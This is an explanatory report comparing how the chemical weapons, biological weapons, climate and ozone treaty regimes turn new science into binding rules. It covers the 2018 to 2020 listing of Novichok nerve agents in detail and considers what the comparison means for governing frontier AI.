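# How treaty bodies track fast-moving science, and whether AI governance can copy them

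## How treaties keep their rules in step with science

Four groups of international treaties, on chemical weapons, biological weapons, climate change and the ozone layer, regulate things that scientists keep learning more about and sometimes keep inventing. The countries that have joined a treaty, called its parties, need ways to find out what has changed and to alter the rules. The four groups do this differently, and some are much faster than others. People who work on AI governance have begun to study these arrangements because they face a similar problem with systems that change within months.

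### Why a treaty goes stale

Treaties reflect what their negotiators knew and feared at the time. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in April 1972, and Richard Guthrie treats it as a product of that moment in *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports for CBW Events from talks in Geneva. He writes that science has since changed both the threats and the ways biology can help people. When the talks opened in August 2026, their chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, pointed to recent reports of people using AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature, something nobody drafting a treaty in 1972 had in mind.

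The convention nevertheless bans such a virus if somebody makes it as a weapon, because the drafters chose broad words. Under Article I, the parties may not develop, make or keep any biological agent or toxin in a kind or amount with "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The *Universalization Toolkit for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), reproduces the article. Lawyers call a rule based on what the material is for a general purpose criterion, and it is the first of the two usual ways to keep a treaty from going out of date. In language before the convention's Seventh Review Conference in 2011, the parties reaffirm that Article I applies to all developments in the life sciences and other relevant fields. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) has a similar rule. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025)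 explains that any chemical that someone intends for use as a chemical weapon counts as one, whether or not it appears on the convention's lists.

A ban on bad purposes doesn't make clear what a factory owner must declare or where an inspector should look. That detail goes in an annex, the technical part of a treaty, which holds lists, limits and methods. The CWC's annex on chemicals contains three lists, called schedules, which set how closely the OPCW, the organisation that runs the convention, watches each chemical. A new nerve agent is illegal as a weapon even if it is missing from the schedules, but the checks that depend on the schedules don't apply to it until it is added.

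The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, controls only the substances on its lists, which at first were some chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and halons. It has no catch-all ban to cover other substances, so an out-of-date list is a more serious problem than in the CWC.

An annex helps a treaty keep up with science only if the parties can change it more easily than the main text. Changing the main text takes an amendment, which usually binds only the states that ratify it, or formally approve it at home, often through their parliaments. Different parties can therefore be bound by different versions of the same treaty. Once an amendment to the Biological Weapons Convention is in force, it takes effect for each remaining party only on the day that party accepts it, according to a summary by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation. *Article XV* of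 the Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this problem by binding all parties at once, but it makes amendments harder to adopt. A majority of all the parties must vote for an amendment, with none voting against, and every state that voted for it must then ratify it, so one slow parliament can delay it for years. The amendment binds every party thirty days after the last of those ratifications.

For technical and administrative changes to the annexes, the same article sets out a much quicker route:

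1. Any party sends its proposal to the Director-General of the OPCW, who has 60 days to work out the consequences and tell the other parties.
2. The Executive Council, a group of 41 member states, has 90 days from receiving the proposal to recommend for or against it.
3. If the Council recommends adoption, all parties then have 90 days to object. Silence counts as approval.
4. The change takes effect for all parties 180 days after the Director-General notifies them of the approval, unless the Council or the full conference of parties sets another period.

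The 60 days run inside the first 90, so an uncontested change takes about a year from proposal to legal force, and no parliament has to ratify it. An objection sends the proposal to the next session of the conference of all the parties, which also settles any dispute over whether the change is technical. The parties used this procedure for a proposal that the United States, Canada and the Netherlands submitted on 16 October 2018, as the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* records.

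### From evidence to a rule in force

A quick procedure for changing an annex covers only the end of the process. Before anyone can propose a change, someone has to notice that one is needed. In every regime, the full process has six steps: evidence appears, someone asks what it means, experts assess it, governments accept or note their findings, the parties decide what to do, and the decision takes effect.

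Published evidence can sit in journals for years if nobody has the job of asking about it. Article 6 of the Montreal Protocol, published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), requires the parties to assess their control measures at least every four years. They must convene expert panels at least a year before each assessment, and the panels must report within a year of being convened. In the climate regime, the parties can also ask for a report on a particular question. In 2015 they invited the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to report in 2018 on the effects of 1.5°C of warming, according to the UNFCCC, the UN's climate secretariat. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is weaker because its Article XII, which appears in UNODA's *Science and Technology under the Biological Weapons Convention*, requires the parties to take new science into account when they review the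 treaty but gives no one the task of assessing that science first.

An assessment here is a reasoned judgement of what the existing evidence shows. The experts who write assessments mostly work from other people's results rather than doing new research.

Governments decide separately how to respond to a finding, and diplomats choose their verbs carefully. Governments that "note" a finding admit that it exists, while those that "endorse" it come close to making a commitment. At the August 2026 talks, delegates debated how their report should refer to a set of biosecurity guidelines named after the Chinese city of Tianjin. China pointed out that an earlier draft had said "endorse" and said it would go no further than "acknowledge". Iran preferred "take note", and the United States wanted to delete the sentence. Scientific findings go through the same kind of bargaining as these guidelines did.

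The climate talks separate agreement on the science from the negotiation of decisions. Technical representatives first agree on scientific conclusions in a standing committee, the Subsidiary Body for Scientific and Technological Advice. The heads of delegation then have those conclusions when they negotiate the decisions of the annual conference.

Much of this runs on consensus, which means that a text passes if no state formally objects. When consensus works, according to Guthrie, no delegation gets everything it wants, but each thinks the good in the deal outweighs the bad. But a single delegation that would prefer no deal can block everyone else. In December 2025 the annual BWC Meeting of States Parties could not agree on its own programme of work or rules of procedure, according to its *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025). Consensus can also delay the science before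 it reaches the rule-makers. Varadhan's *Top global climate science body suspends meeting without deal on major review* (2026) reported in October 2026 that the IPCC's member governments had again failed to agree when to publish their next review, after nearly three years of argument. In early December they settled the panel's 2027 budget but still not the timeline, according to Basu's *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (2026).

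The timing of review conferences can also delay changes to both weapons treaties. All the parties meet at these conferences, usually every five years, to examine how the treaty is working, and a proposal that isn't ready in time may have to wait for the next one. Meyer warned in August that unless the negotiators found a way for the 2027 conference to put some of their decisions into practice at once, those decisions would have to wait until 2032.

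### Measuring the delay

Regimes that work so differently can be compared on three measures. Assessment time runs from when evidence becomes available until the review body issues its finding. Decision time runs from the finding until the parties decide. Entry time runs from the decision until it takes legal effect.

In an invented example, chemists publish evidence in January that a solvent missing from a treaty's lists is dangerous. A government asks the treaty's experts about it in June, and they report the following March. The parties vote to restrict the solvent that December, and the restriction takes effect six months later, in June. Assessment time is 14 months, including the five months before anyone asked the experts to start. Decision time is nine months and entry time is six, for a total of 29 months.

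If the experts had worked faster and reported six months earlier, in September instead of March, but the parties had still met only in December of the following year, the restriction would have come on the same day. Assessment time would have fallen by six months and decision time would have grown by six. This is the main reason for keeping the measures separate, because no one can tell from a total of 29 months whether to hire more scientists or hold more meetings.

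The starting date is the least certain part of the measurement, because evidence may be in a classified file or a company's records long before outside experts can see it. In those cases, the date depends on whose access to the evidence counts.

### The four regimes

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons and requires its parties to destroy any they have. The OPCW (Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons) carries out the inspections. Its *Working together for a world free of chemical weapons* lists 193 member states. The convention required the organisation to have a Scientific Advisory Board. The Trench's *Constructive ambiguity, or the insertion of science review in the CWC* recounts that the Director-General appoints the board's members for their expertise, after consulting the parties,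 and can set up temporary working groups on single questions.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since March 1975, bans biological and toxin weapons and has 189 parties. It has a small support unit in Geneva but no inspectors and no standing scientific body. Its review conferences are meetings of diplomats. Some delegations bring scientists, and governments submit papers on new technology, but the delegates speak for their governments and are there to agree on a text. A working group of the parties is now negotiating over a science and technology mechanism whose experts would act in their own capacity. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes progress in August on how often the mechanism would report. The working group's last scheduled session opens on 7 December 2026.

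The climate regime rests on the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change of 1992, with the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 and the Paris Agreement of 2015 under it. Its members try to limit global warming and adapt to it. Every nation on Earth signed the framework convention, according to Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean*, but the United States left the Paris Agreement in January 2026 and will leave the convention on 27 February 2027, according to E&E News' *Clock starts ticking for US withdrawal from climate treaty* (2026). The IPCC, which reviews the science, is not part of any of these treaties. Two UN agencies, the World Meteorological Organization and UNEP, created it in 1988, four years before the convention, and its first report helped to start the negotiations. The panel is independent of the treaties but not of governments, although UNFCCC's *Background*,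 a page on cooperation between the two, simply calls it independent. The IPCC describes itself as an organisation of 195 governments, and their representatives take the major decisions in plenary sessions. Volunteer experts write its reports, and the panel does no research of its own. The reports are meant to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", according to an IPCC (2021) fact sheet, so they set out options and leave the choice to others.

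The Montreal Protocol, adopted in 1987 and in force since January 1989, phases out chemicals that destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. Developing countries got a grace period before their limits began. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) gives the number of parties as 198. In 1989 the parties set up three panels, which review the evidence. One covers the science of the ozone layer, one the environmental effects of its loss, and one the technology and economics of replacing the chemicals. The parties need an amendment to add new substances, but they can tighten the limits on those already listed by making an "adjustment", which binds all parties without ratification.

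### The question for frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, including unreleased ones. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) studied five security arrangements, including the two weapons conventions above, and concluded that agreements on AI may need structures that can adapt quickly and governing bodies with strong in-house technical expertise. Such expertise should shorten assessments, but it does much less to shorten a two-year wait for a meeting or the wait for ratification. The question is whether a body that judges what frontier AI systems can do could turn evidence into a binding rule before newer models make its finding obsolete, and what evidence, timetable and legal effect it would need to do so.

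## The chemical weapons board and the listing of Novichok agents

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a standing scientific body, the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, and an annex listing chemicals, which the parties can change in about a year if nobody objects. Both faced a hard test in 2018, when someone in an English city used a nerve agent that was not on the convention's lists. The parties had never changed those lists before, and they took until June 2020 to add the agent and its chemical relatives. The OPCW's documents give a date for almost every step.

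### How the Board works

Under Article VIII of the convention, the Director-General, who heads the OPCW, sets up the Board so that he can give the parties specialised advice on science and technology, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board on Developments in Science and Technology* (2012). The Board therefore formally advises him, not the parties. It can recommend that the parties consider changing a list, but it can't put a proposal to them.

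The Board has 25 seats, and its members serve as individuals, not as delegates of their governments. Tang and Curty (2019), then the Board's chair and vice-chair, set out the other rules in *Briefing to States Parties*. Members serve three-year terms, with no more than two in a row, and elect their own chair. Seats can stand empty for months. In September 2019 seven were open, and the next appointees would not start until January, according to an OPCW note (2019).

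The full Board meets once or twice a year, and members spend much of that time hearing from other people. At the session the OPCW (2024) describes, members who could travel met in The Hague, the rest joined by video, and seven outside speakers briefed them on subjects including persistent nerve agents. The Board then reports to the Director-General, who sends the report to the Executive Council with his response.

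Questions that need more than a few days go to temporary working groups, which may bring in outside experts. The OPCW (2023) lists earlier groups on education and outreach (2012 to 2014), verification (2013 to 2015) and investigative science (2018 to 2019), each of which lasted about two years. The groups depend partly on donations, and the European Union has paid for several. Australia and Saudi Arabia have donated to the Board's other work.

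The Board's largest product is its report for the review conference held every five years. The 2018 edition ran to 83 pages. Tang and Curty count 27 events and 32 shorter reports that contributed to it.

The Director-General answers these reports in a separate paper, which turns the science into proposals diplomats could agree to. In the OPCW's *Response by the Director-General to the Report of the Scientific Advisory Board* (2013), he told the coming conference that it need not take any specific action on nanotechnology, which the Board had called an important emerging field. He also offered the conference three sentences it "may wish" to adopt on the growing overlap between chemistry and biology. He can also delay the Board's proposals. The Board had wanted to let laboratories send each other samples of two toxins, five milligrams or less, without 30 days' notice. He replied in 2010, and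 again in 2013, that this needed more legal and technical analysis.

The OPCW's own staff, the Technical Secretariat, can act on some of the Board's advice without waiting for diplomats. By January 2013 it was already carrying out many of the Board's recommendations on how to test samples for ricin and how to analyse blood and tissue. Advice addressed to the parties is harder to put into effect. The review conference of November 2018 ended without consensus or an agreed document, according to the OPCW (2019). The parties noted the Board's 83-page report, and the chair issued non-binding recommendations.

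### The working group on AI

The Board followed AI for more than a decade before it had a working group on the subject. It pointed to the growth of shared chemical databases in 2012, gave AI part of a chapter in 2018 and held a two-day workshop in 2022. In 2023 it recommended that the OPCW watch AI-assisted chemistry closely. The Director-General met ten outside experts in April 2024 and announced a temporary working group that July. The OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the group's final report, recounts this history.

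The group had 15 members from 14 states parties, and it had calendar year 2025 to do its work. The full group met three times, in The Hague in April and September and in Shanghai in June. Because the field moved so fast, members also held biweekly video meetings from March to November. They heard 26 presentations, 13 from invited experts, ten from members and three from Secretariat staff. The group says it based its recommendations mainly on what the outside speakers told it, so its evidence was largely expert testimony.

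Its central finding is that AI is already changing the parts of chemistry the convention is concerned with. Software can now plan how to make a given molecule, working backwards to ingredients a chemist can buy, and can predict how toxic a new molecule will be. The OPCW could use such tools to anticipate weapons that are not on any list, but others could use them to design such weapons with less training and in less time.

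The group was especially interested in automated laboratories, where machines carry out the chemistry and customers may never enter the building. These laboratories are still most common in advanced research, but companies now sell them in modular form. If the work no longer needs skilled workers on site, the signs that have traditionally revealed a weapons programme could change.

The 16 recommendations are mostly practical. The Secretariat should:

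- keep a list of companies that sell synthesis-planning software, paying special attention to products that anyone can use without an identity check;
- draw up warning signs of misuse, such as odd patterns of queries, and share them with national authorities;
- build a system that reads the parties' declarations and flags inconsistencies, with a human expert approving every record;
- hire data scientists and software engineers;
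- use AI to search for new routes to known warfare agents, especially routes that start from unlisted chemicals.

None of the 16 recommendations proposes a change to the convention or its annexes, so the report triggers no legal deadlines. That fits the group's mandate, which was to identify risks and opportunities. Hotchkiss and Mousannif, the Board's secretary and the group's vice-chair, describe the analysis as "policy-neutral" in their briefing *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*, and leave political considerations to the Director-General and the parties. The recommendations on staff and software will also need money, and the parties, who control the budget, can't always agree on it. In 2019 they passed the next year's budget by 106 votes to 19 after consensus failed, according to the CWC Coalition's *The 24th Conference of States Parties* (2019), a series of daily reports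 by Richard Guthrie.

The group concluded that, given the pace of change, "no single, time-limited assessment can remain sufficient". Its own report came out in March 2026, 20 months after the Director-General announced the group and six months after its last full meeting, so the discussions could not cover anything that new models made possible that winter. The first recommendation is therefore to keep monitoring the field through regular staff assessments, expert meetings, small groups drawn from the Board, or some mix of these. The group does not specify how often this should happen.

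### What anyone knew about Novichok agents

"Novichok", Russian for "newcomer", is a loose name for several families of nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War. Like sarin and other older agents, they block an enzyme the nervous system needs to work.

Novichok agents were left off the convention's first lists on purpose, or at least with some governments' knowledge. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) says that Western governments knew of the programme by the 1990s but did not raise it in the treaty talks, because they feared exposing their intelligence sources and drawing attention to a new class of weapon that others might copy.

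The chemistry became public gradually. Vil Mirzayanov, a whistleblower who had been a chemist in the Soviet programme, printed chemical structures in his memoir, *State Secrets*, at the end of the 2000s. Other authors printed different structures under the same name. Kelle's *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* traces one group of these to Soviet journal articles and patents from the late 1960s and early 1970s. Those papers said little about the chemicals' uses, apart from a few mentions of pesticides, and never called them weapons. Publications outside Russia linked the chemicals to the word "Novichok" decades later, but gave readers no way to check the link.

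The Board took up the subject in April 2011. In its 2012 report, it wrote that it had "insufficient peer reviewed scientific information" to assess whether the agents existed or what they could do. According to a separate OPCW summary of the report, the name "Novichok" came from a publication by a former Soviet scientist, and the Board made no specific recommendation to revise the lists, although some observers had called for one.

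The Board's answer was fair, given that it had contradictory drawings and no measurements. But peer review is an odd standard to apply to a secret weapons programme, because the people with the data have strong reasons not to publish them. The governments that had kept quiet in the 1990s presumably still had the same reasons in 2012. The Board works largely from open literature, which was never going to be good enough in this case.

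### From Salisbury to the Board's reply

On 4 March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian agent who had moved to Britain, and his daughter Yulia in Salisbury. The British government blamed Russia, which denied involvement. Britain asked the OPCW for technical help. An OPCW team collected its own samples, and several designated laboratories (outside laboratories that have passed the OPCW's proficiency tests) confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical. The OPCW's summary, published on 12 April, described the substance as a toxic chemical and did not use the word "Novichok".

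The Director-General's request to the Board has the date 30 April. He circulated it to all the parties on 2 May, in the OPCW's *Request for Information from States Parties on New Types of Nerve Agents* (2018), and asked any state with useful information to send it by the end of the month. He noted that no peer-reviewed article contained any information on the Salisbury chemical, while journals were already printing speculation about it. He wanted the Board to:

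- list the structures that people had suggested as new nerve agents, and find out whether anyone had made them;
- summarise any credible data on toxicity, detection and treatment;
- work out which of the chemicals, if any, the existing schedules covered;
- name the gaps in knowledge.

Twelve members volunteered and worked by correspondence. They finished on 3 July 2018, after about nine weeks. Kelle's footnote dates the reply to 3 July 2019, which looks plausible because the document's number belongs to the Board's 2019 session. But the OPCW's *Scientific Advisory Board 2018* (2019) lists the reply under 2018, and Kelle's main text puts its publication three days after a second poisoning on 30 June 2018. The Director-General had also asked for a briefing before a Council session that opened on 11 July 2018.

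That second poisoning happened in Amesbury, near Salisbury. Charlie Rowley and Dawn Sturgess found a discarded perfume bottle that contained the agent, and Sturgess died after spraying it on her wrists.

In its reply, summarised in the OPCW account of its 2019 session, the Board said it had identified the relevant chemical families, but for some structures it had found no experimental data and almost nothing on toxicity. It found no established peaceful use for any of the families. Most of its advice concerned protection. Inspectors needed training, equipment and medical countermeasures, and laboratories needed reference samples. Because none of the necessary information had been published, the Board urged governments to share what they had in ways that would not help anyone make the agents. It also recommended considering whether the schedules should change.

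The Board went further in 2018 than it had in 2012, although the open literature had scarcely improved. Kelle writes that no one could have scientifically confirmed the published claims at either date. But by 2018, people had been poisoned in two British towns, and several laboratories had identified the same molecule in real samples.

### Article XV in practice

Some governments wanted to change the lists before the Board had started work. On 4 April 2018 Guatemala asked the Secretariat whether the Salisbury attack might justify using the quick procedure in Article XV. Two weeks later Russia suggested that the Director-General draft the changes himself, but he couldn't, because only a state party can make a proposal under Article XV. No state did so for another six months.

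The United States, Canada and the Netherlands then made a joint proposal, and Russia made a separate one within seven weeks.

| Step | Time allowed | Joint proposal | Russian proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A party submits a proposal | No limit | 16 October 2018 | 30 November 2018 |
| Director-General evaluates it | 60 days from receipt | 14 December 2018 | 29 January 2019 |
| Executive Council recommends for or against | 90 days from receipt | For, 14 January 2019 | Against, 25 February 2019 |
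| Any party may object | 90 days from the recommendation | Russia objects, 9 April 2019 | Burundi objects, 9 April 2019 |
| Conference of all parties decides | Next session | Adopts, 27 November 2019 | Adopts a shorter version, 27 November 2019 |
| Change binds all parties | 180 days after notification | 7 June 2020 | 7 June 2020 |

Each step took nearly all the time allowed, but none missed its deadline. The evaluation of the joint proposal took 59 of its 60 days, the Council decided on the ninetieth day, and Russia objected with five days to spare. This punctuality is the main virtue of the procedure. A government that dislikes a proposal can delay it only by objecting openly, and the objection leads to a fixed meeting.

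The Secretariat is responsible for the scientific work in this procedure, and the Board has no formal role in it. Several parties suggested that the Board review both proposals and find a compromise, but under the same rule as before, any compromise would also have to come from a state.

The dispute was partly about which chemicals belonged on Schedule 1, the strictest list. The joint proposal covered two large families of Novichok agents, one of which includes the chemical that the Salisbury attacker reportedly used. Russia's proposal had five parts. According to Costanzi and Koblentz, the first two overlapped with the joint proposal and the third was a single further Novichok compound. The fourth covered carbamates, unrelated nerve agents that the United States had studied during the Cold War but never turned into weapons. The fifth was a group of chemicals that some books had described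 as Novichoks, but the Secretariat judged that it did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1. Because Russia had submitted all five parts as a package, doubts about the fifth kept the Council from approving any of them.

Political disputes slowed the process. In January Russia distanced itself from the Council's consensus on the joint proposal without blocking it. In April it objected to the proposal, and Burundi objected to the rejection of the Russian package. Under the convention, an objection turns a technical change into a matter of substance, which the conference of all parties decides by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds vote. Russia then suggested four-way talks on a merged text, but the other three sponsors refused. In September 2019 Russia dropped the disputed fifth group, which removed the last obstacle to agreement.

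Many of the diplomats had to learn some chemistry, so the Secretariat held briefings for them. It found that drawings of molecules worked better than chemical names, which can fill a whole line of print. On 27 November the conference adopted both proposals together. No delegation asked to speak, and people in the room applauded. Guthrie wrote for the CWC Coalition that few people would have predicted this a year earlier.

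The Director-General notified all the parties on 10 December, and the changes took effect 180 days later, on 7 June 2020, according to the OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019). (Kelle gives 20 June, which is more than 180 days after the notice.) If nobody had objected in April 2019, the joint proposal could have taken effect around mid-October that year, so the objections delayed the changes by nearly eight months. They also made the list longer, because two of the four new entries, the single compound and the carbamates, came from the Russian proposal that the Council had turned down.

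### Already illegal, then listed

Under the general purpose criterion, the nerve agent used against the Skripals was a chemical weapon, even though no schedule listed it at the time. Article II of the convention exempts toxic chemicals only if they are intended for an allowed purpose, such as medicine, industry, research or protection against chemical weapons, and if their types and quantities fit that purpose. A laboratory may keep a small amount of a nerve agent to test gas masks, but a government couldn't plausibly justify making a tonne of it for that purpose.

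The schedules don't narrow this criterion, since they open by stating that they do "not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". The Board relied on the same rule in 2012, when it told the parties that the definition already covered every candidate chemical, including Novichoks.

Listing the agents added requirements for declarations and inspections. Once the new entries took effect, a state with a facility for making the agents had to describe it in detail, accept an early inspection and declare each year's planned work in advance. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research or medicine are exempt.

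The listing also helped inspectors recognise the agents. In 2012 the Board had warned that inspection teams could not test for unlisted chemicals on site and had to send samples away, which it called a weakness in detecting the return of chemical weapons. The Executive Council later approved reference data on several of the newly listed chemicals for the OPCW's analytical database.

Listing the chemicals probably added few sites to inspect. The Secretariat knew of no commercial use for any of them and expected few new declarations. A state also does not have to declare a facility that it has already torn down. Costanzi and Koblentz point to the institute at Shikhany where, according to former Soviet weapons scientists, the first Novichoks were made. Russia announced in April 2018 that it would demolish the institute.

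Governments and companies let inspectors in partly because the convention protects the information inspectors see. Its Confidentiality Annex makes the Director-General responsible for guarding that information, limits access to OPCW staff who need it for their work, and provides for a commission to settle disputes over leaks. The OPCW is also cautious about releasing scientific information. By April 2020 it had still not published the Board's full reply on nerve agents. It did not publish the details of Russia's proposal either, and outsiders learned them only when the US Commerce Department asked American companies how the new entries would affect them.

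Costanzi and Koblentz warned in April 2020 that one of the new entries covered a single compound when it should have covered a whole family, so someone could make a close relative that was not on the list. In August 2020 someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Germany asked the OPCW for help, and the OPCW reported a nerve agent that was on none of the schedules, with a structure that combined features of several chemicals added that June. As with the Salisbury agent before it was listed, using this agent was illegal, but the rules for declarations and routine inspections did not cover it. Kelle concludes that lists will always have this weakness and recommends that the parties reaffirm and clarify the general purpose criterion.

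### Advice that waited

The parties added Novichok agents to the schedules about two years after the Board suggested considering it. On two other questions, the Board answered early but the parties took decades to decide.

The longer-running of the two is about the words "produced by synthesis". Part IX of the convention's Verification Annex requires parties to declare plants that produce more than 200 tonnes a year of ordinary organic chemicals by synthesis. In the early 1990s that mostly meant conventional chemical plants. Industry has since moved more of its bulk production to biological processes, in which living cells or enzymes carry out the reactions. If those processes count as synthesis, parties have to declare the plants that use them, and inspectors can visit. Otherwise, these rules don't cover a growing part of the industry.

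In 1999 the Board recommended that such plants should count. It repeated this in broader terms in 2012, saying that any process designed to form a chemical substance is synthesis. In January 2013 the Director-General drew the parties' attention to this, added that their practice in declaring such plants varied greatly, and promised options for making it consistent. A group of parties that deals with industry matters took up the Board's later recommendations from 2015. The group was still discussing the question in June 2019, twenty years after the first recommendation, and the parties still held a variety of views, according to the OPCW account of that month's Board session.

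The delay came from a disagreement over what the treaty's text means, not from a scientific dispute. The Board's position hardly changed, and new evidence could not have settled what a phrase in the treaty should cover. A broad reading would bring new declarations and inspections for some countries' industries but not others', which gives some parties a reason to leave the phrase vague. Article XV's deadlines start to run only when a state proposes a change to the text, so a disagreement over the existing text can go on for as long as the parties let it.

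The second question was whether police may use drugs that act on the central nervous system, for example by releasing them as an aerosol to knock people out. The convention allows toxic chemicals for "law enforcement", a term the negotiators left ambiguous to reach agreement. In 2003 the Board wrote that such a compound with a sufficient margin of safety was unlikely to be found. In 2012 it objected to the word "non-lethal" because any chemical can kill at a high enough dose. It explained that a drug that is safe in a hospital can be deadly as an aerosol, because some people breathe in far more than others and the dose has to work fast. It described the technical discussion as exhaustive and saw no reason to continue without new information about specific chemicals.

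Diplomats handled the matter from then on. Australia proposed more precise terms in 2014. By the conference of November 2019, Australia, Switzerland and the United States were preparing a decision to declare that aerosol use of these drugs is not legitimate law enforcement, and many delegations spoke in support. The parties adopted a decision to that effect in December 2021, 18 years after the Board's first warning, but had to put it to a vote.

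## Biological weapons review conferences and the planned science mechanism

The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) have no standing scientific board, so they review new science themselves at conferences of diplomats. Since 2022 they have been negotiating over a body of experts to help with these reviews. By 6 December 2026, the day before the last scheduled week of talks, they had agreed on most of its design but had not decided to create it.

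### Science review by diplomats

Governments have a duty under Article XII to consider new science, so they and the Implementation Support Unit, the convention's secretariat, write background papers before each review conference. For the 2011 conference, Gandhi (2012) lists the unit's report on the 2007 to 2010 meetings and working papers by India and other countries. According to CBW Events, there were more than 30 working papers, counting all subjects, when the 2022 conference opened.

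Nobody is responsible for checking these papers against each other or judging which is right, and the support unit is too small to do it. When the parties prepared for the 2022 conference, the secretariat consisted of three of the unit's officials and a documents assistant, according to a United Nations report. Delegates discuss the papers, a drafting committee works on a text, and the conference tries to adopt a final declaration by consensus.

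Diplomats also change posts every few years. Before the 2022 conference, several organisations taught diplomats how scientific advice works. Richard Guthrie estimates in *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026) that perhaps a handful of those they taught were still attending by February 2026.

Some of the newest science reaches delegates only at side events. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance organised a briefing for 20 August 2026 by staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory on what current AI systems can and cannot do in biology. The programme published by UNODA listed a 45-minute session before the day's negotiations. No delegation had to attend, and the parties had no duty to respond.

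### What a final declaration can change

A final declaration records what the parties agree the convention means. When science advances, the declaration mainly serves to reaffirm that the ban in Article I covers the new work. A government that joined the declaration then can't easily argue later that a new technique falls outside the treaty.

But the parties can't use a declaration to add an agent to a list or tighten a limit, because the convention has no annex and so no lists or limits. They also can't count on each other to do what a declaration encourages. In 2011 they encouraged one another to report "at least biannually" on their cooperation in peaceful biology, and repeated this in 2016. In August 2026 British diplomats asked whether "biannually" meant twice a year or every two years. According to CBW Events, delegates checked the other five official languages, all of which had "every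 other year". An official of the support unit added that very few governments had ever sent a report and that he was fairly sure none had sent two in a year, according to a United Nations transcript.

Even then, Russia objected to rewording the sentence because the negotiators had no mandate to revise earlier conferences' decisions. Changing old declarations and adopting new ones are both hard because they require consensus.

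### The failed protocol and the yearly meetings

In 1994, a special conference of the parties set up the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a legally binding protocol that would give the convention the machinery it lacks. One draft by the group had annexes with lists of agents, toxins and equipment, and rules for investigating suspicious facilities and outbreaks in the field. It also came with a questionnaire about which city should host a new BWC organisation. The parties would have had to update the lists regularly, a problem the chemical weapons regime later had with Novichok agents.

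The talks collapsed in 2001, after the United States rejected the draft. The Ad Hoc Group's mandate still formally exists, because the parties stated in 2022 that their new negotiations did not replace it.

After 2001 the parties held short meetings in the years between review conferences. From 2012 to 2015 they had ten days a year for all these meetings, and science was one of three standing topics (BWC Meeting of Experts, 2012). For 2018 to 2020 they scheduled a separate two-day expert meeting on science each year (BWC Meeting of Experts, 2019).

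These meetings produced few decisions, partly because the parties never agreed to let yearly meetings make them. Some governments want to reserve that power for the review conference. The 2017 meeting did adopt a work programme, but only because the 2016 conference had failed to agree on one and handed over the task. The expert meetings also followed the review conference's rules of procedure, so scientists could speak freely but only governments could agree on text. The need for consensus also limited the agenda. According to the BioWeapons Prevention Project, some governments resisted any discussion of verification (checking whether states comply), so it stayed off the list of topics for years.

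### The decision of 2022

At the 2022 review conference, the parties put verification back on the agenda. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the conference, later said its main achievement was to break "a 21-year-old deadlock". The parties also set up the Working Group on the strengthening of the Convention, which is open to all of them and works by consensus. They gave it seven topics and 15 working days a year from 2023 to 2026.

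At the review conference, the states parties decided "to develop with a view to establishing" a mechanism that would assess relevant science and advise them, according to the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025). They did not create the mechanism then, and the Working Group first had to recommend how to set it up. The conference made the same commitment to a second mechanism, for international cooperation and assistance.

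The conference had urged the group to finish before the end of 2025. Under a December 2024 plan, a special conference would have adopted both mechanisms early. Russia blocked the plan near the end of that month's session, relying on a reading of the group's mandate that the vast majority of parties did not share, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Sixth Session and some reflections* (2025). Yet in the same month the Russian Foreign Ministry (2024) called for a Scientific Advisory Committee to analyse new developments and make recommendations. Russia therefore says it supports scientific advice, and it has objected mostly on procedural grounds. Guthrie thought in 2025 that Russia was using such objections to prevent discussion of the substance.

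### The trial in Trieste

By then scientists had already tried out the design that most delegations preferred, a hybrid of a large body open to experts from every party and a small one that studies the same question more closely. The InterAcademy Partnership (2024), a network of about 150 academies of science, engineering and medicine, used AI as the test question to find out whether this design was practical and would produce real scientific discussion.

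The trial had two stages. An online meeting on 14 November 2023 stood in for the large body and narrowed the questions. The small body met in Trieste, Italy, on 27 and 28 February 2024. The organisers invited 38 participants from 32 countries, plus 20 online observers, according to the InterAcademy Partnership's *Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention*. The vice-chairs came from Uganda, Trinidad and Tobago, Switzerland and the United States, and one of the rapporteurs came from the Pasteur Institute of Iran. After three briefings and a general discussion, the participants split into two groups. Each group considered how AI could help or harm both international cooperation and security.

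They thought AI-aided protein design was the most immediate concern, because the methods that produce new drugs could also produce toxins or infectious proteins. They suggested that a temporary working group study it. They also cautioned that turning an AI-generated design into a weapon still takes a laboratory, equipment and skilled people. They added that nobody had reported a concrete attempt to develop a biological weapon with AI, and that protein design tools did not yet extend to anything as complex as a virus.

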